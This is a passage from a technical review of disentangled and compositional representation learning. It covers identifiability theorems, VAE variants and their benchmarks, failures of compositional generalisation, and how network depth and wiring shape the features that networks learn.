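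To test the theory, Simon and colleagues generated 3, 6 or 9 factors, independent or correlated, and mixed them using functions with orthogonal columns. They then trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that learn the distribution of the data, half of them with a penalty for non-orthogonal columns. The table gives the averages for six independent factors. For comparison, it includes a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds noise to its features during training, and β-TCVAE, a version with a stronger penalty on dependence between features. The first row gives the average correlation between each feature and the factor matched to it.

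| | Flow | Flow with orthogonality penalty | VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| MIG | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The ordinary flow mixed the factors thoroughly, as we can see from its other scores, even though its correlation was a respectable 0.71. A predictor with access to all the features could still recover the factors almost perfectly (0.98 for informativeness). With the penalty, flows did about as well on correlated factors as on independent ones.

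The VAEs did better than the ordinary flow, even without an orthogonality penalty. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which is independent for each feature and, according to earlier proofs, indirectly pushes the columns towards right angles. To test this, they gave a VAE a more flexible noise distribution without that effect. Average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes (computer-drawn scenes with one object each) and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites (simple flat shapes). This VAE was still under pressure to learn independent features, so that pressure can't fully explain the VAEs' success.

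These experiments are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for its use on photographs. The flow experiments used data built to meet the theorem's conditions, and each observation was a short list of numbers. The penalty requires computing the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. Results were worse with nine factors, where the learned space sometimes folded over itself. Simon and colleagues added another penalty to keep the boundary of that space in place, which requires some prior knowledge of the data.

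### Parts that interact little

Another approach starts from the observation that a scene consists of parts. In 2023, Lachapelle and colleagues proposed additive decoders. A decoder is a network that turns features back into an image, and an additive one draws each part separately and adds up the results:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Each z is a slot, a block of numbers that describes one part. If z₁ and z₂ are the positions of two balls, moving the first has the same effect on the image wherever the second is, so the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ is zero.

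A rival description might use the sum and the difference of the two positions. It could reproduce every image, but its mixed second derivative is (f₁″ − f₂″)/4. This isn't zero, because f₁″ is concentrated in the pixels around the first ball and f₂″ in those around the second, so an additive decoder cannot use the rival description. But if each ball's position affected the pixels only linearly, both second derivatives would be zero and an additive decoder could use it. The method therefore requires some nonlinearity within each part.

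*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. A car can move without changing the street, but its front half can't move without its back half. The principle allows different objects to affect each other, as when a shiny cube reflects a nearby cylinder, as long as the effect is simpler than the interactions within an object.

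Brady and colleagues measure the complexity of interactions between slots by their order. With no interaction, each pixel depends on only one slot. With first-order interaction, two slots may affect the same pixel, but their effects add up, as in an additive decoder. With second-order interaction, one slot may change how strongly another affects the image, but any third-order derivative involving both must be zero. For a chosen order n, their principle requires that different slots interact at order n or lower, and that any way of dividing a slot leaves pieces that interact at a higher order. They proved that, under some further technical conditions, this makes the slots recoverable for n up to 2, and they conjecture the same for higher orders.

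On two synthetic data sets of simple objects, a model trained with a penalty on interactions between slots separated the objects about as well as slot attention, an architecture designed for that purpose.

The theorem guarantees less than human-aligned features require, because each slot is recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible recoding of the numbers inside it. The slot for a car would contain the car's colour and position, but they could be thoroughly mixed across those numbers. The guarantee is therefore useful for the concept "car" but not for "red".

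Occlusion violates the assumption. When an opaque object moves in front of another, the pixels where they overlap no longer depend on the one behind. No low-order interaction exactly reproduces this on-off change.

The interaction conditions also apply to unseen combinations, which is an advantage over assumptions about how factors are distributed. Someone who has seen dogs only in houses can still recognise a dog in a park. Knowing how often dogs and houses occur together doesn't determine what a dog in a park looks like, but an additive decoder does, because it has learned the contributions of the dog and the park separately.

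### Decoders and encoders

Most classifiers, including concept bottleneck models, contain only an encoder, which maps pixels to features. *Generation Is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that a designer generally can't build these interaction conditions into an encoder. A decoder takes the slots as input, so a designer can write "slots 1 and 2 do not interact" into its structure. That rule also covers slot combinations that never appeared in training. The matching rule for an encoder depends on the directions in which images can change within pixel space, and those directions are unknown for unseen combinations.

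One of their theorems applies when the number of pixel values in an image is at least the cube of the number of factors. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which meets this condition for up to 53 factors. The theorem shows that for almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives an encoder could have at a point, some decoder that satisfies the interaction conditions has an inverse with exactly those derivatives. A penalty on the encoder's derivatives at that point therefore can't separate good encoders from bad ones.

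The researchers tested the argument on computer-generated, photorealistic images of 32 kinds of animals against 10 backgrounds. In one experiment, they trained models on 11,520 images and tested them on 32,000 with new pairings, such as a penguin in a desert. All the models were about 99.8% accurate on familiar pairings. On new pairings, encoders trained without labels and with little or no pretraining did poorly. Large-scale pretraining or added supervision generally helped.

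The decoder can be used on new combinations in two ways. In "search", the encoder first estimates the slots, and an optimiser then adjusts them until the decoder reproduces the image. In "replay", the decoder generates images from new combinations of familiar slots, and the encoder trains on them. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new animal–background pairs for every encoder, and search improved it further. Another experiment used new combinations of animal and texture, such as a blue elephant. Search helped there too, but replay was impossible because an animal's texture and shape shared a slot, so the model couldn't recombine them.

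The title overstates these results. The theorems show that a designer can't guarantee generalisation by constraining an encoder, but an encoder might still generalise, and some with large-scale pretraining did. When the new images paired two animals that never overlapped, every encoder was nearly perfect. Brady and colleagues also used labels to train the classifier that read animals and backgrounds from the slots, and the search procedure favoured slots that this classifier classified with confidence.

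### The shortest description

A more general proposal is to prefer whichever factors give the shortest description of the data. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether AI can discover human concepts from raw experience in this way. He measures the length of a description by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A split of experience I into parts P₁ and P₂ must allow any one of the three to be recovered from the other two. The excess information of the split is

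Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

It is high when the parts repeat each other or contain something that was not in the original.

Suppose a program draws a shape in one of 6 sizes and 32 positions, all equally likely and independent. Encoding the size takes about 2.6 bits per image on average and encoding the position takes 5, for a total of 7.6. A rotated coordinate mixes size and position, and generally has a different value for each of the 192 combinations. Encoding each of the two rotated coordinates separately therefore takes 7.6 bits, or 15.2 in total, so minimising the total number of bits clearly favours size and position.

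With continuous, uniform settings, the advantage almost disappears. The theorem's rotated coordinates are then as random and independent as the originals, so they take equally many bits. The rotated program differs only in its extra conversion step, whose length is fixed however many images there are. Hu's equations hold only up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the complexity, so this difference can be too small for them to detect. Changing the programming language can also change Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, so a language with the conversion built in could reverse the preference.

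Hu points out that putting everything in one part and leaving the other empty also gives an excess of about zero, so he doesn't rely on the minimum alone. His method gives each part a working compressor and assigns each contested piece of the data to the part whose compressor gives it the shorter description. This is practical and avoids having to compute K exactly, which no program can do. But the result then depends on which compressors the designer supplies, and that choice is itself an inductive bias.

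As evidence that short descriptions lead to human concepts, Hu notes that many cultures have independently arrived at something like "water" and that people can learn a concept such as "avocado" from a few examples. He proves that a small set of examples can single out a split only if it has low excess information, so easily taught concepts must have low excess information.

An economical way of splitting data into factors may not match any concept that people use. Image files usually store red, green and blue intensities, so a short program can use these directly but needs an extra formula to compute hue. People also distinguish between things that have different consequences, such as poisonous and edible mushrooms. The two may look almost the same, so separating them would do little to shorten the description of a set of photographs.

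### Have these results overturned the theorem?

The impossibility theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement only in the absence of inductive biases. Orthogonal columns, additive parts and short programs are such biases, so the newer results agree with the theorem and show which biases are enough. Hu likewise says his own proposal "coexists naturally" with the theorem. Simon and colleagues instead write that their result "directly challenges" the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

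The flow experiments illustrate the theorem. Flows with and without the orthogonality penalty matched the data distribution about equally well, but only those with the penalty reliably recovered the factors.

Data can sometimes refute an assumption. If no additive decoder can reproduce a set of images, additive parts did not produce them. A successful fit is much weaker evidence for the assumption, because a rival model that starts from mixed factors and first undoes the mixing fits the same images, as in the theorem.

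Simon and colleagues accept part of this. They describe orthogonality as a criterion for what counts as a meaningful concept, not as a property to verify in each data set, so the theorem applies to any factors that satisfy the criterion. Whether those factors are the concepts people use is a separate, empirical question.

### Colour and lighting, shape and pose

Size and position pass the geometric tests in a simple drawing. Enlarging a square about its centre and moving it sideways change the image in perpendicular directions, and a program can easily produce every combination of size and position.

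Colour and lighting do not meet the orthogonality condition. Suppose a lamp of strength l shines on an object with paint of brightness c and on a background of brightness b. The object's pixels have the value c × l, and the background's have b × l. Brighter paint brightens only the object, while a stronger lamp brightens both the object and the background. Because both changes brighten the object's pixels, the dot product of their columns is positive, so the columns are not orthogonal.

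The apparent brightnesses of the object and the background are orthogonal, since they affect different pixels. However, they can't occur in every combination, because a dim lamp that darkens the background also limits how bright the object can look. Neither this description nor the one in terms of paint and lamp meets both conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to this scene. People usually think in terms of paint and lamp, and they call a white shirt white even in the shade.

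Interaction asymmetry doesn't help here either. Multiplying paint brightness by lamp strength is a second-order interaction, which the principle allows between concepts only if the interactions within each concept are more complex. But paint brightness just scales the pixels. On a black background, paint brightness and lamp strength can't be recovered from single images, because dark paint under a strong lamp looks exactly like light paint under a weak one.

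Shape and pose fit the assumptions somewhat better. Stretching an ellipse and turning it change the image in perpendicular directions. But a circle looks the same however it is turned, so its orientation can't be recovered, which violates the theorems' requirement that the mixing function be invertible. Solid objects have the same problem whenever the view hides a part. If a mug's handle is behind it, small turns don't change the image, and the mug looks like a cup without a handle.

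## Do disentangling autoencoders find the factors in practice?

Most attempts to learn disentangled features from unlabelled images have used the variational autoencoder (VAE) or one of its variants. On standard test images, these models often separate the factors far better than a plain autoencoder, although the assumptions behind their design don't guarantee this. Later work traced much of this success to the way VAEs add noise and to the test images.

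### The objective, term by term

A VAE's encoder outputs two numbers for each feature, a mean μ and a variance σ². During training, the feature's value is a random draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the decoder must rebuild the image from the draws alone. For each image x, training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + β × ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

where x̂ is the rebuilt image and j runs over the features.

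The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the random draws. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each feature's Gaussian is from the standard one, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero when a feature has the standard distribution for every image, but such a feature is pure noise. Moving the mean away from zero adds μ²/2 to the divergence, and reducing the noise adds more the smaller σ² becomes. For example, a feature with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.3. Training therefore makes a feature precise only when this lowers the reconstruction error by more than β times the increase in divergence. In practice, some features end up with very little noise, and the rest become pure noise that the decoder ignores.

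The original VAE sets β to 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value, such as 4. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the effect of the larger value as a narrower bottleneck, which encourages separate features but makes the reconstructions less accurate.

Averaged over all images, the KL term is the sum of three quantities: the mutual information between images and codes, the total correlation of the features, and the mismatch between each feature's overall distribution and the standard Gaussian. Total correlation is KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), where q(z) is the distribution of whole codes across the data set and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of one feature. It is zero exactly when the features are independent. A large β penalises all three quantities, so it also removes information about the image from the codes. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies only the total correlation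 by β. FactorVAE penalises the same quantity but estimates it with a second network, trained to tell real codes from codes that combine features of different images. DIP-VAE instead pushes the covariance of the features towards that of independent features, as *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) explains. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on the information in the codes and relaxes it gradually, so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time.

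### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also compared six of these methods (β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE) in the 2019 paper that contained their impossibility theorem. They trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets of flat shapes, rendered scenes, cars and toys. They repeated each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine such things as a network's starting weights. They scored the resulting 12,600 models with six metrics, including MIG and DCI disentanglement.

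The choice of method mattered less than the penalty strength and the random seed combined. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a poor penalty strength but a good seed often beat runs with a good strength but a poor seed, and no method was consistently the best. The exact percentages depend on the six strengths that the researchers fixed in advance for each method.

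Luck matters because the good runs are hard to recognise. All six metrics require the true factors, and quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the estimated total correlation, did not reliably predict the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the method and strength on one data set and using them on another. With the same data set and metric but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. The figure fell to 62.6% with a different metric, 59.3% with a different data set, and 54.9% when both changed. Ties count as successes, so the last figure is hardly better than chance. Picking out a good model therefore requires at least a few labels.

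Users normally take the means μ as the representation, not the noisy draws. Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the draws less dependent on one another, but made the dimensions of the means more dependent. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the covariance of the means directly.

One of the main arguments for disentanglement was that classifiers trained on disentangled representations would need fewer examples. To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have a higher ratio. But few of the models learned well-disentangled representations, so the test is weak evidence about how much such representations could help.

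Disentangling autoencoders are still sensitive to the random seed. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained each model under ten seeds and found that the codes differed markedly between seeds. For each family of models, it reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, which it describes as a best case. The 2019 results suggest that this seed needn't produce the most disentangled code.

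### Why the features line up at all

Trained VAEs often have one feature for size and another for position, but in 2018 the cause was still unknown. This separation was puzzling because the idealised VAE objective has the same value however the codes are rotated. The objective compares the codes with a standard Gaussian, which rotation doesn't change, and the decoder can undo the rotation.

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) found that variational autoencoders (VAEs) disentangle because the encoder adds noise to each feature independently. This noise pushes a VAE towards directions similar to those of principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. They call this an accident because they assume that designers chose independent noise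 for computational convenience.

Their worked example is a decoder that turns two features, *a* and *b*, into three pixels with the values 4*a* + *b*, −3*a* + *b* and 5*a* − *b*. Noise in *a* changes the image more than noise in *b*. If the noise has variances σₐ² and σ_b², it adds 50σₐ² + 3σ_b² to the reconstruction error, where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². The KL term depends on the sum of the variances' logarithms, so it limits how small their product can be. If that product is 1, the error is smallest when *a* has little noise and *b* has a lot, and it is then 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5.

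Without noise, the decoder can still produce exactly the same images after the code is rotated by 45 degrees. But the effects of the two features become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest possible error rises to 2√(30.5 × 22.5) ≈ 52.4, because noise in either feature now adds substantial error. Rotating the original code by only about 5 degrees improves it slightly, making the effects of the two features exactly perpendicular and lowering the error to its minimum of 23.2.

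Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a fixed KL budget, noise causes the least error when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal at every image. Later identifiability theorems rely on the same condition. The proof assumes that the model either encodes each feature precisely or ignores it, an approximation that held for more than 90% of training in their experiments. It also implies that if two factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, every rotation of them gives the same loss, so the noise doesn't favor any particular rotation.

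In an experiment on dSprites, Rolínek and colleagues removed the cause by letting the encoder's noise be correlated across features. The β-VAE's disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. Among β-VAEs that differed only in their seed and training time, those whose decoders were closer to orthogonal had better scores.

So a VAE finds the factors when they happen to be the directions along which the images vary most in each neighbourhood. To test whether the benchmarks owe their results to this coincidence, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, altered the images slightly while keeping the factors the same:

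1. They trained a β-VAE several times and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled run.
2. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, computed from its true factors. The pattern had to make the images easier to rebuild from the entangled code and harder to rebuild from the disentangled one. It could change a pixel by at most 0.175 on 3DShapes and 0.1 on dSprites, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
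3. They trained new models from scratch on the altered images. As a control, they trained others on images with random noise of the same strength.

The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) also use the order of images in time, but PCL is not a VAE.

| | 3DShapes: original | Altered | Random noise | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise |
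|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On 3DShapes, every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images, while random noise did no harm and PCL was unaffected. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because random noise also lowered the VAEs' scores and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed pattern did. SlowVAE also relied on the coincidence, even though its use of time should, in theory, make the factors identifiable. Retuning the penalties recovered little of the loss, except at strengths that left the models with too few active features to represent all the factors.

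The experiment shows that high scores on these benchmarks are poor evidence for how well a VAE would do on other images, even images with the same factors. Because Zietlow and colleagues optimised the pattern to make VAEs fail, it doesn't show that natural photographs lack the helpful structure, and they leave open whether photographs do.

### New combinations of familiar factors

Researchers originally hoped that a model that separates the factors could handle combinations absent from its training data. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that such a model should be able to recombine the factors' known values. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) reported an encouraging case, in which a VAE trained on images of a circle that never appeared in the middle still encoded and drew circles there almost perfectly.

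Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and 3DShapes with certain images left out. They then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing images, making the tests harder in steps.

| Test | Example of what training left out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | Small ellipses in one corner, at certain angles | All models succeeded |
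| All images that combine certain values of some factors | Squares in the right half, though other shapes appeared there | All models failed |
| Some values of a factor altogether | Every shape in the right half | All models failed |

The degree of disentanglement affected how a model failed, but not which tests it passed. For a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew another shape that had appeared there in training.

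None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder alone and gave it the true factors as its input. This decoder failed the same two tests. They then tried a task that requires recombination. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as to redraw the first with the shape of the second. Training on this task produced highly disentangled codes. When they left a single combination out of training, the error was no higher on the missing images than on familiar ones, but when they left out a whole range, it rose from 50 to 346.

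Failure on the last test is less surprising, because recombining known values cannot produce a new one. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found the same failure with colour. Given a cube in a colour absent from training, a VAE with perfectly disentangled factors always redrew it in a colour from training.

*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether the encoder or the decoder caused the failures. The group used the two-image task to train models whose features matched the factors almost perfectly on familiar images. On unseen combinations, errors appeared in the encoder, before decoding. It gave squares on the right side of the image codes that resembled those of familiar images. An encoder trained with the true factor values as labels failed in the same way. Concept bottleneck models also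 depend on a trained encoder, so full labels on the training images do not ensure correct concepts in new combinations.

Montero and colleagues also reproduced the earlier success with circles. When they replaced the circle with a triangle and a square, and left one of these shapes out of the middle, the same architecture failed.

Whether a model succeeds seems to depend on how the factors combine in the image. On 3DShapes the models could rebuild unseen pairings of floor colour and wall colour, because each colour determines its own set of pixels. The models failed on pairings of shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. Two newer designs, one with discrete features for properties such as shape and another based on symmetry groups, also failed on such pairs. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still finds interacting factors the hard case, and calls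 the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation unclear.

### Emergent languages as an alternative

Rebuilding images is a demanding test, and a representation that fails it might still support a good classifier. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel tested this in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022). They trained models without labels on 10% of the factor combinations in each of two data sets, froze them, and fitted a linear model with a few hundred labels to predict each factor. They then measured its accuracy on the other 90% of combinations. The data sets were dSprites and a set of real photographs of objects held by a robot arm.

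They compared β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs with "emergent language" autoencoders, which resemble the speaker and listener networks in Andreas's experiments. A speaker network turns an image into a short message of discrete symbols (for example, up to 10 symbols from a vocabulary of 256), and a listener network rebuilds the image from the message.

Raising β improved the disentanglement scores on dSprites but made predictions on new combinations worse. In most cases β = 0, which removes the penalty, was best. The emergent-language models did better than the disentangling ones, especially when labels were scarce. Neither the disentanglement metrics nor a common measure of compositionality in messages predicted well which models would generalise.

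The result for emergent languages is less useful for readable features than it sounds, because the linear models did poorly on the messages themselves. They worked well on the list of numbers that the listener computes from a message, but nothing suggests that those numbers match human concepts. The photographs have seven factors with 100 possible values in total, so seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could describe any image. The emergent-language models did not learn such a compact code, and they generally did better with longer messages or larger vocabularies.

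Xu and colleagues also chose the missing combinations at random. Even with 90% of all combinations missing, squares would still appear on the right in some training images, so their test differs from the ones that Montero's models failed.

### When the code is perfect from the start

Two papers from 2025 help explain why a decoder or classifier can fail even when its input is perfectly disentangled. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues trained networks to take an x and a y coordinate and draw a blurred spot at that position. The training data covered every value of x and every value of y but left out a block of positions, such as the middle of the image.

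For positions inside the block, the networks typically drew several spots. The output was close to a sum of training images, some with the right x and others with the right y. Measurements showed that the effects of the two coordinates became increasingly mixed in layers closer to the pixel output. The networks had fitted the training images without learning to place a spot where the given x and y meet.

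Liang and colleagues found two remedies, both of which make the network represent each coordinate separately as a pattern in the image. The first is an architecture that gives each value of x and each value of y its own image-sized grid of weights. A penalty keeps the grids simple, so they come to resemble vertical or horizontal stripes. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.

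The second remedy was to add images of stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate alone. Networks trained only on stripes drew crosses at new positions, but a modest number of spot images taught them to draw only the intersection. With stripes added, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to the image's width, rather than roughly as the cube of the width as it did with spots alone.

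These remedies work in a toy problem where the two factors are known, and both use that knowledge. Someone must already know what the factors are to draw each one in isolation. It also isn't obvious how to draw a property like shape in isolation.

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analyzed kernel models mathematically. These models keep their features fixed and learn only how to weight them, so their predictions depend on how similar a new input is to each training example. Lippl and Stachenfeld assumed an ideal code, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red square is then as similar to a red circle as to a blue square.

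They proved that such a model can respond to a new input only by adding up values for the components and partial combinations that occurred in training. With two components, its output on a training input is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂), where the last term can store any exception to the sum of the first two. For a new pair, that term is absent, so the output is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

If a model's output for a new pair (x, y) is a sum f₁(x) + f₂(y), it can add two numbers but can't judge whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and all the pairs below are new. The output should be higher for (A, C) than for (A, F), which requires f₂(C) > f₂(F). It should also be higher for (D, F) than for (D, C), which requires f₂(F) > f₂(C). No values satisfy both, however much information the training pairs contain about the groups.

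Even a task that only requires addition can go wrong, because training spreads the answer over all three terms and the share in f₁₂ is lost on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For one family of addition tasks they derived its exact size. The model's answer to v₁ + v₂ is m(v₁ + v₂), with

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S measures how strongly the code represents single components as opposed to the pair, up to a maximum of ½, and p is the number of values that training pairs with every other value. If S is 0.4 and training includes only pairs that contain a zero, then p = 1 and m = 0.67, so the model's answer to 3 + 1 is about 2.7. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. Only when S = ½, and the code contains nothing about the pair as such, is the answer exact.

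The theorem covers models with fixed features, so it might not hold for a network that changes its features during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore tested ordinary deep networks on pairs of images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. Each category had an assigned number, and the networks had to add the numbers for the two images. Their sums for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant proportion, as the formula predicts, and were more accurate when the training pairs were more varied.

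In another task, a cue indicated which of two images determined the answer, category 1 or category 2. The training data for the hardest version left out every pair in which the first image belonged to category 2 and the second to category 1. In the remaining data, the cue alone predicted the right answer two thirds of the time, but that prediction was always wrong for the missing pairs. All three types of network did worse than chance on those pairs. When training left out fewer of them, the cue was less predictive and the networks did better than chance.

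## How do depth, wiring, normalisation and training data shape the features?

The comparisons of disentangling autoencoders mostly varied the training objective, not the network's layout. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the objective fixed and varied the number of layers and the connections between neurons. They found features that look like reusable parts only in a narrow range of designs. Their networks are small, and most of them produce a single image each.

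### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. Each image was generated by a small network that took a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they wanted as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the weights and connections of the chosen networks to produce the next generation, and one lineage led to an image of a skull.

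Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained a second network to draw the same skull. They rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one, replaced its weights with random numbers, and ran gradient descent until the two pictures matched. Both networks take only pixel positions as input, so the output of every hidden neuron can be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' images were irregular patchworks, and the skull became symmetrical only in the final layer.

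Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they tried distorted the skull in ways with no obvious name. They call the trained network's features fractured, because the network computes the same thing several times in separate places, and entangled, because properties that should be independent change together. They hypothesise that conventional training towards one fixed target tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, even in large models that perform well.

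Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network has tidy features that are merely rotated, so that no single neuron shows them. When they moved all the weights at once in random directions, the evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still fell apart.

Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about large models. In all three trials, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the objects being counted. They accept that such errors fade in larger models, but argue that the fracture could remain underneath, as it does in the perfect copy of the skull. That is possible, but then good behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, and the only way to test it is to look inside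 the model.

The skull is also a doubtful example of what a learner can do unaided. Nobody labelled an eye or a mouth, but people chose the parents in every generation, so human taste shaped the evolved network. The two networks differ in search algorithm, in whether they had a fixed target and in human selection, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences produced the tidy features.

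### A narrow range of depth and wiring

Do and colleagues tested whether the wiring was responsible. The evolved networks are unusually sparse, with most possible connections missing. When the researchers kept this wiring, gave the remaining connections new random weights and retrained by gradient descent, some of the symmetrical features came back. The result was fragile, and training never recovered the original solution, even though the wiring allowed it.

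They next looked for a way to find good wiring without an evolved network to copy. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts from a trained network with all its connections:

1. Record the output of every neuron in a layer across the whole picture.
2. Pair each neuron with the one in its layer whose output is most similar, and keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Delete one neuron of each pair at random, along with its connections.
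4. Retrain the remaining network, and repeat.

On the skull, pruning reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer shapes and consistent symmetry. The threshold is one divided by the number of active neurons, which is only 0.05 in a layer of 20. The method therefore removes many neurons that are far from duplicates, and pushes the rest towards unrelated outputs.

To score a network, Do and colleagues shift each non-zero weight in turn, redraw the picture, and have a small vision-language model (which takes both images and text) compare it with the original. The score is the share of weights that pass. Three established pruning methods, Lottery Ticket, Wanda and LLM-Pruner, scored 0.00 on all three test pictures (the skull, a butterfly and an apple). Only similarity-based pruning scored above zero. Its lowest scores were 0.05 for the skull and 0.07 for the other two,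 and its scores were higher with optimisers that fitted the picture more closely. The networks in this comparison had equal numbers of weights, so sparsity alone can't explain the difference, and it matters which connections remain.

It is unclear what the score measures, however. By its definition, a weight passes if the shifted picture still shows the same object, and the judge's "yes" marks a pass. But under the published prompt, the judge should answer "yes" if the picture shows a meaningful change, which is the opposite. If the definition is right, a weight with no effect would pass, although it contributes nothing to a compositional design. If the researchers counted the "yes" answers to the published prompt, the score is closer to Kumar and colleagues' test, in which a good weight changes something recognisable. Do and colleagues say that the scores agree with what they see in the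 neurons' images, and those images are the better evidence.

Depth had a sharp effect. The best network for the skull had 12 layers, and the tidy features disappeared with 11 or 13. Do and colleagues found that the best depth grows with the complexity of the picture, measured by how poorly the image file compresses, and they use this to predict a good depth for new pictures. The prediction is a range that extends six layers either side of the estimate. If one extra layer is enough to spoil the features, a designer still has to try most of the depths in that range and needs a way to recognise success.

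They also offer a plausible theory of why larger networks don't become tidier by themselves. If a picture consists of P basic patterns, a network needs at least log₂(P + 1) layers, rounded up, to combine them in pairs. Every extra layer or neuron adds more ways to fit the picture, and most of these scatter a pattern over several neurons, so the share of tidy solutions shrinks as the network grows. At the ideal size, their own table puts this share at 0.0026 for three patterns and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for ten, which contradicts their claim that it approaches 1 there and that gradient descent must therefore find a tidy solution.

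A small simulation with three striped patterns supports part of the theory. Tidy solutions were most common at the predicted width of six neurons and became rarer in wider networks, but they occurred over a broader range of depths than predicted. The networks' input was a list of the stripes to draw, so they only had to keep the factors separate, which is much easier than finding them in an image.

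Do and colleagues studied only small fully connected networks because nobody knows what a compositional solution would look like inside a convolutional network or a transformer. The effect weakened as the task became more realistic. Features separated only partly for a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the separation disappeared when one network had to generate the skull, the butterfly and the apple. An image classifier has to handle thousands of objects with a single depth.

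### Filters and normalisation in standard networks

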